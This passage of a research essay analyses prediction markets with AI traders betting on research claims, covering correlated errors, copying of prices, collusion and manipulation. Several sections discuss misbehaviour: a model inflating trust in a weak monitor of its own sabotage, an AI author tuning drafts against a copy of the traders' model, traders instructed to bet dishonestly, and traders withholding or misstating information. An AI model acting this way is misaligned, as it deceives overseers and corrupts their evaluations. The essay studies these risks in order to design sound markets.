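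Real claims may be harder to judge than these ideas. In half of the cases, Bansal and colleagues asked for changes that would worsen the score, to get a mixture of outcomes. A harmful change is probably easier to spot in that mixture than among ideas that were all meant to help. The models also had no paper arguing for a particular result. A trader would have to decide whether to believe a finished, fluent report, and the report might sway its judgment.

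Bansal and colleagues checked whether models were more optimistic about their own ideas than other models were, and found almost no difference. Favouritism therefore doesn't seem to be a problem in markets where the author and the trader run on the same model, though an impartial model could still miss the same mistakes as its copies.

The evidence on unpublished research ideas is thinner. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) tested a forecasting system on ideas for new ways of prompting language models. About half the ideas came from an AI system and half from human experts, and none had appeared online. Researchers carried out each idea and compared it with an existing method. The forecasting system picked the winner in 21 of 33 comparisons (63.6%). With so few comparisons, its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 45% to 80%.

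### Forecasting the news

AI systems have made faster progress on ordinary forecasting questions about politics, business and world events. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a team of ten professional forecasters led the ten best AI systems by about 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, puts the lead at 0.26 points, which is a statistical tie. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) compares AI models with people who have the best forecasting records and reaches a similar conclusion.

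These results are good evidence that current models can weigh information and turn it into a sensible probability. They are weaker evidence that the models can judge research claims. A forecaster of news events can search for recent reports, polls and other people's forecasts, but there may be nothing published about a research claim beyond the paper itself.

Seeing other people's forecasts helps a forecaster a great deal. ForecastBench takes some of its questions from betting markets and tells forecasters the current price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by August. Of those with enough settled market questions to judge, 442 scored worse than the price they had been given, and none reliably beat it. A forecaster who copies a good price will get a good score, but a trader who copies it earns nothing and adds no information to the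 price. A new market on an AI system's claims would have no good price to copy until someone supplied one.

Wilson's results also suggest that a market should be selective about its AI traders. A team of all 274 AI systems in the contest trailed the professionals by 12 points, far more than the best ten did. Shifting budgets towards traders with good records might do much of this selection automatically, if enough bets are settled.

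### Leakage and a fair test

A language model can seem to predict a result that it has already read about. The replication outcomes used in the mixed markets are now public, so anyone who repeated that experiment with a newer model could not tell forecasting from memory. Sehwag and colleagues guarded against this by using recent papers and switching off web search. These precautions may not be enough, since researchers often present results at conferences before publishing them.

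Researchers who use commercial models usually can't inspect the training data. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) acknowledges that the model in one of its three case studies might have seen the trial's results. The researchers compared a question that asked the model directly about citations with ten questions about the papers' quality. The quality questions gave better predictions, which is evidence against memorization because a model that remembered the citation counts should have done best when asked about them directly. This is a sensible check, but the model might still have remembered which papers had become famous and rated them more highly. Another case study used private data, which is a much stronger safeguard.

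The surest way to keep results out of the AI traders' training data is to record every forecast before anyone runs the check. A random audit does this automatically if the sponsor draws the claims after trading closes. The sponsor would also have to keep the traders from seeing the author system's private notes, which may reveal how the work turned out.

A fair test would compare the traders with better alternatives than a coin toss. The mixed markets and Takagi's experiment both beat a coin toss by scoring below 0.25, but much or all of that advantage disappears against a forecaster who knows only the overall success rate. The organisers should also ask a single strong model for a probability on each claim, to check whether trading improves on that model's forecasts.

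Checking the claims will account for most of the cost. Expert researchers took an average of 103 hours to carry out each of the unpublished prompting ideas, so 200 of them would need more than 20,000 hours. AI systems could do much of this work for computational claims. When Bansal and colleagues had two models carry out the same 66 ideas, the results nearly matched for 58 of them. In most of the other eight, the idea left important choices open or one model stopped its run too early. A person could check for both problems before accepting a result.

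A useful test would also vary what the traders can see and do. Some could read only the paper, others could also read the code, and a third group could spend $20 on computing to rerun part of the work. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, the strongest models predicted somewhat better when they saw the code change as well as a description of it, although most differences were within the margin of error. No published test has yet let AI traders pay for their own evidence on research claims.

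## What happens to the price when AI systems trade with one another

An AI trader that judges claims well on its own may add almost nothing to a market that already contains others like it. It may repeat their mistakes, misread their bets, copy the price, or leave a wrong price alone because correcting it isn't profitable.

### How many forecasters a crowd of copies is worth

Averaging forecasts helps because individual errors partly cancel. Suppose *N* forecasters are equally accurate, each one's error has variance σ², and any two forecasters' errors have a correlation of *r*. The error of their average then has variance

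σ²[1 + (*N* − 1)*r*]/*N*.

If *M* forecasters made independent errors, the variance would be σ²/*M*. Setting the two equal and solving for *M* gives the effective number of forecasters:

*N*eff = *N*/[1 + (*N* − 1)*r*].

Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by *N* gives 1/[*r* + (1 − *r*)/*N*], which is always below 1/*r* when *r* is between 0 and 1. At *r* = 0.70, even a million forecasters are equivalent to fewer than 1.43 independent ones. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) traces the formula to the statistician Leslie Kish, who published it in 1965.

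Begin and colleagues measured *r*, the correlation between traders' errors, in markets of AI traders. Ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, each started with $100 and bet on quiz questions with two possible answers. Their *r* was 0.70, which made the ten copies equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Markets with 5, 10, 20 and 40 copies were right on 66% to 70% of questions, while one copy working alone was right on 70.2%.

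One cause is preference training, which trains a model to give the kinds of answers that people or other models have rated highly. Begin and colleagues compared models before and after this training. The correlation rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in an 8-billion-parameter model and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a 70-billion-parameter model. By the formula, ten copies of the larger model were worth 1.9 independent forecasters before the training and 1.3 after it. But each copy's accuracy also rose from 68% to 78%, so a sponsor would still want the trained model, but shouldn't pay for ten copies of it.

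Begin and colleagues also tried to make the traders' errors less alike:

| Traders | Error correlation | Worth of ten traders |
|---|---|---|
| Identical copies (baseline for the next two rows) | 0.60 | 1.6 |
| Copies with different amounts of randomness in their answers | 0.45 | 2.0 |
| Copies told to play different roles, such as sceptic or expert | 0.44 | 2.05 |
| Models from different families | 0.40 | 2.2 |

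Giving the copies different roles did not detectably reduce accuracy, while varying the randomness may have lowered it by about four points. Even with traders from different model families, no number of them could be equivalent to more than 2.5 independent traders.

These were small models, mostly with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the questions came from a test designed around common misconceptions. Models trained on the same online misconceptions will tend to get the same questions wrong on such a test, so the correlation could be lower on research claims.

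Larger models from different companies make similar errors too. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 forecasting questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, which would make the three models together only as informative as 1.2 independent forecasters. Spiro gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical range among people. But Spiro defined the error as the forecast minus the outcome, which raises the correlation when nobody can know the answer. Two forecasters who always say roughly 50% have nearly identical errors even if they reason in different ways. The 0.77 therefore reflects both shared mistakes and unpredictable outcomes, and isn't comparable with the 0.40 above.

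The best evidence on how much a different model adds to a team comes from Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*. They had five models forecast 113 events and tested all 101 ways to build a team of five forecasts with at most three from any one model. The best team used four of the five models. Grok 4 ranked third in accuracy on its own, but leaving it out lowered the score by 1.7 points on a scale where always saying 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1 points, because other models could replace either one. Aitchison and colleagues chose the best team on the same questions they used to score it, so luck may account for some of these differences.

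### When traders run on the author's model

Shared errors do the most damage when the traders run on the same model that wrote the claim. That model has already had a chance to correct its mistakes, so only the ones it missed reach the market.

Suppose the model that writes the papers detects 70% of serious faults when it rereads its drafts, and drops the drafts in which it finds them. Of 100 faulty drafts, 30 reach the market. A trader that also detects 70% of faults, but whose misses are unrelated to the author's, would catch 21 of the 30. If their misses had a correlation of 0.40, the trader would catch about 13, and at 0.70 it would catch only six.

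Experiments on simpler tasks show the same problem. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) had language models check one another's solutions and found that they accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions resembled their own. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested six models on questions about medical images, without telling them who had written each answer. The odds that a model accepted a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high if it had written that answer itself. A model that accepts 30% of other models' wrong answers would then accept 50% to 79% of its own.

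Excluding the author's exact model doesn't remove the problem. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models judge other models' answers. All nine gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. The researchers also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes.

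Some studies seem to conflict with this. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) had three AI agents review 117 AI-written papers, and differences in the reviewers' strictness mattered more than any favouritism towards their own work. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found that models prefer model-written text in general, with no detectable extra preference for their own. But the verification studies are the better guide to how a market would price a faulty claim, because they looked only at wrong answers. If AI systems wrote all the claims, a general preference for model-written text would also raise prices across the whole market.

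An author could also exploit the similarity. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) warns that an AI system that revises its paper to please a judge from its own model family can make the paper look better without improving the result. An AI author could do the same with a market by testing each draft on a private copy of the traders' model and submitting the one with the highest forecast.

### Working out what other traders know

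Traders with different evidence can still produce a bad price if they can't learn from one another's bets. Galanis tested this with three AI traders, who bet in turn through a market maker using the logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR). Each trader received part of the information needed to answer a yes-or-no question. Together they always had enough, and in theory rational traders would have reached the answer at every level of difficulty. The first wave, in January 2026, covered 1,772 markets and eight models.

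| Level | Condition for the contract to pay | Median price on the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | At least two of three facts are true | Almost 1 |
| Medium | All three facts are true (one is false) | Almost 1 |
| Hard | All three facts are true (they are) | 0.73 |
| Very hard | Exactly two facts are true (all three are) | 0.50 |

At the first three levels each trader knows one fact. At the hardest level each trader knows two and has to deduce the third. Call the facts A, B and C. The first trader sees that B and C are true, but doesn't know A, so it leaves the price at 0.50. The second sees that A and C are true and does the same. The third sees A and B, and should reason as follows:

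1. If C were false, the second trader would have seen one true fact and one false one, and would have needed to know B.
2. If B had been false too, the first trader would have seen two false facts and pushed the price to 0. It didn't, so the second trader would have concluded that B was true.
3. Exactly two facts would then have been true, and the second trader would have pushed the price to 1.
4. It left the price at 0.50, so C must be true. All three facts are true, and the contract pays nothing.

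The AI traders rarely managed this. People mostly fail at such puzzles too. Experiments suggest that few manage more than two steps of reasoning about what others know. In a research market, the equivalent clue is a trader who reads the code and then doesn't trade. The others could learn from that, but they would have to think about why it didn't trade.

In April 2026 Galanis ran 576 more markets with three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These models got the price within 0.10 of the truth in all the medium markets and in 51% of the hard ones, compared with 87% and 44% for the four strongest teams in the first wave. At the hardest level they succeeded in 17% of markets, about the same as the first wave's 19%. But the share of prices that were confidently wrong fell from 30% to 10%, and the share near 0.50 rose from 38% to 66%. An overseer would much prefer an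 uninformative price near 0.50 to one that gives false reassurance.

Letting the traders post public comments didn't improve prices. The traders' private notes averaged 84 words and their public comments averaged 40, and some comments withheld or misstated what the trader knew. A sponsor that wants traders to share evidence should therefore require something others can check, such as the log of a rerun.

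### Copying the price

Problems start when AI traders buy because the price has just risen. A trader that only copies the current price as its own estimate doesn't cause them, because it has no reason to bet.

Suppose a claim opens at 0.50, with *b* = 100, and one AI trader misreads a table and buys until the price is 0.80. Ten others assume the first trader knows something and buy $10 worth each, which takes the price to 0.93. An overseer sees a high price and eleven buyers, although all eleven bought because of one misread table.

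ForecastBench, a forecasting test, shows how much models rely on market prices. It gives entrants a market price from ten days before their forecasts are due, and its organisers ran their own baseline models on the same questions with and without that price. According to Dominus, the models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 50. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9, so the models' adjustments made the forecasts worse on average.

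One anonymous entrant's forecasts were within half a percentage point of the market price on 67% of questions. Dominus points out that this doesn't prove the entrant copied the market, because a good forecaster with the same evidence could arrive at similar numbers. The average forecaster did best relative to the market when the price was closest to 0.50. If research markets behave similarly, AI traders will be most useful on unsettled claims and least useful when they adjust prices near 0 or 1.

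### Would AI traders collude?

Programs that learn from their own profits can behave like a cartel. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulated a financial market in which traders had private information and learned by trial and error. The traders kept their profits above the competitive level without communicating or agreeing on anything.

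Dou and colleagues identify two ways this happens. In some markets, the programs trade cautiously until the price suggests that a rival has become aggressive, then punish it by trading aggressively themselves. In others, a learning bias makes them all abandon certain strategies too early. Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, describes the outcome as traders reacting too little to information, so prices reflect less of what the traders know. Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion requires an agreement. That may matter to a court, but the price is equally uninformative whether or not the behaviour counts as collusion.

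Language models can also keep prices high when they act as sellers. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) told copies of an open model to maximise long-run profit in a simulated shop market. Prices were 22% above the competitive level with two sellers, 36% with three, 11% with four and 3% with five. Pairing a patient seller with a short-sighted one cut the markup from 22% to 10%, and giving one seller less data about its rival cut it to 7%. Pairing a larger model with a smaller one barely changed the markup, because the smaller model followed the larger one's lead.

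Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) warn in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* that a high price in a market of AI traders may be a sign of clumsy trading rather than collusion. They had 11 AI buyers and 11 AI sellers trade through an order book, in a setting where people quickly settle near the competitive price. The AI traders did so slowly or not at all. GPT-5.4 mini did best. Groups running on the larger GPT-5.4 made only two to four trades per round on average, when six would have been efficient, partly because they kept improving their offers by one cent at a time.

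Most of the danger from collusion doesn't carry over to an LMSR market with an honest check at the end. Colluding sellers profit at their customers' expense, but traders who collude against an LMSR market maker have nothing to gain from a wrong price. If two traders know that a claim priced at 0.50 has a 0.80 chance of passing, they earn the most together, on average, by moving the price to 0.80. The LMSR formula also sets every quote, so AI traders can't agree to keep a wide gap between buying and selling prices, as they could in an order book.

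An informed trader could still profit by correcting the price only partly if less informed traders keep pushing it the wrong way, since they might learn from a full correction and stop. Collusion is also a serious threat in self-resolving markets, where traders can profit by all giving the same report. But the sponsor would benefit if AI traders colluded by dividing the claims among themselves, because they wouldn't all pay to rerun the same code.

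### AI traders with a stake in the claim

An AI trader may care about a price for reasons other than profit, as human manipulators do. For example, its operator may have written the paper whose claim is being traded. The trader can have an even more direct interest in a safety claim, such as whether a monitoring program catches sabotage by a certain model. If that model had goals of its own, it would have a reason to make people trust a weak monitor, and every trader running on it might push the price up without needing to communicate.

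Begin and colleagues tested a simple form of dishonesty by telling some of the ten traders to work out the correct answer and bet against it. They then compared the market with a debate in which the same model argued for one answer or the other. Guessing would have been right 50% of the time.

| Honest traders | Dishonest traders | Market right | Debate right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 67.6% | 74.0% |
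| 5 | 5 | 59.2% | 67.3% |
| 2 | 8 | 58.8% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 9 | 59.6% | 44.0% |

Debate did better than the market while at least half the participants were honest, probably because they could correct one another's reasoning. It did worse once most were dishonest, since dishonest debaters can repeat false arguments freely, while dishonest traders have to spend money on every bet. Only the last row shows a clear difference, though, and a market that is right 60% of the time isn't much use either.

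In another test, the dishonest traders skipped any bet when the correct answer's price was already above 0.65. Accuracy with two honest and eight dishonest traders rose from 55% to 77%, higher than that of a single honest model. Begin and colleagues argue that the high cost of overturning a confident price deters manipulators. But part of the gain may come from how the test was set up. The model often misidentifies the correct answer, and a dishonest trader that bets against its own wrong answer is betting on the right one. If the 0.65 rule used the real answers, it would have blocked many harmful bets but allowed these accidental corrections.

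Galanis's traders hid information without anyone telling them to lie, but they did it badly. They became more open in rounds 3, 6 and 9, the possible lengths of the game, even when they knew more rounds would follow. A trader that planned ahead would have withheld its information until its last turn. More capable models may learn to do this, which is a reason to base the rules on what a trader stands to gain rather than on whether anyone has caught it deceiving.

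### What AI traders add

Ten copies are worth only 1.4 forecasters, but most AI claims would otherwise have hardly any. In the earlier example, 200 people who each follow 50 of 10,000 claims provide an average of one trader per claim. Takagi's test cost about three cents per claim for five forecasts, so covering all 10,000 claims the same way would cost about $300, though stronger models would cost more. Even one mediocre forecast per claim helps a sponsor decide where to send its human experts.

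AI traders can also read a paper's code, its data and all the related claims on the day it appears. If someone discovers that a dataset has reversed labels, an AI trader can find every claim that depends on it and correct the prices within minutes. Human traders would probably correct the prices of only the best-known claims and forget the rest.

Evidence from financial markets is fairly encouraging. Aldridge describes research showing that algorithmic trading narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices and made quotes more informative. Algorithmic traders also amplified the US stock market's "Flash Crash" of May 2010, when offers to trade became scarce. In a laboratory experiment that Galanis cites, language models kept an asset's price close to its real value in a setting where people regularly produce bubbles. But Galanis also cites research in which algorithmic trading led others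 to put less effort into gathering information. Human experts may stop trading if they spend an afternoon on a paper and find that AI traders have already taken the easy profits.

### Rules for admitting AI traders

A sponsor could ask each AI trader for a sealed forecast before showing it any price. It would combine the forecasts into an opening price, let everyone trade, and score the forecasts on the claims it audits. Traders that depend on copying would do badly in the sealed round. The sponsor could also use the forecasts to estimate *r*, the correlation between traders. With 200 audited claims and a measured correlation of 0.70, the true correlation would probably lie between 0.62 and 0.76, which makes ten traders equivalent to between 1.3 and 1.5 independent ones.

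Sealed rounds delay the first price. Aldridge notes that when Taiwan's stock exchange replaced frequent auctions with continuous trading in 2020, the share prices of small and medium-sized companies became more efficient. A delay of a day should matter less for a research claim than for a stock. Sealed forecasts also can't replace shared evidence. For example, all three traders in Galanis's hardest puzzle would have submitted 0.50.

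The sponsor should therefore add model families rather than more traders from the same family. Begin and colleagues measured correlations of 0.68 within a family and 0.40 between families. At those correlations, one trader from each of four families provides as much information as 1.8 independent forecasters, and ten from each provide only as much as 2.1. The sponsor could spend the money saved by using four traders instead of 40 on giving each family different evidence, for example by letting one rerun the code and another test the method on new data.

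None of this works unless the sponsor knows which model each trader runs on. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, note that companies update the models they host, so a trader may change without its operator doing anything. They recommend recording the model version, instructions and settings behind each decision, and treat a trader's own explanation as weak evidence of why it traded. An operator could still lie about its model, so for important claims the sponsor could run the models itself and let operators supply only the instructions. The sponsor should also bar traders that run on the author's model, or on the model that a safety claim is about, unless they provide evidence that others can reproduce.

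Limits on how much AI traders can bet should apply to each model family as a whole. Suppose ten AI traders with an error correlation of 0.70 share a market with one equally accurate person whose errors are unrelated to theirs. If all eleven have equal weight, the group provides as much information as 1.6 independent forecasters. This rises to 2.4 if the person has 42% of the weight, which is the best share. Under an LMSR with *b* = 100, ten copies with $50 each could push a price from 0.50 to above 0.99, but a $50 limit for the whole family would stop them at 0.70. The limit would also restrict how far a family that had found a real mistake could move the price, so the sponsor should lift it for any trader that submits a reproducible test.

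Finally, the sponsor needs some markets without AI traders to find out whether those traders improve prices. It could open a second, human-only market on a few hundred randomly chosen claims and audit those claims for both markets. There are too few human experts to cover more claims, and they may consult language models anyway. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) cites a study in which trading in hard-to-analyse companies became more one-sided after ChatGPT's launch, as it would if investors had started relying on the same models. Spiro found no significant effect of this kind among Metaculus forecasters, but the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it measured. The sponsor could ask people in the human-only markets to work without AI and pay them for their time, but a ban on AI would be hard to enforce.
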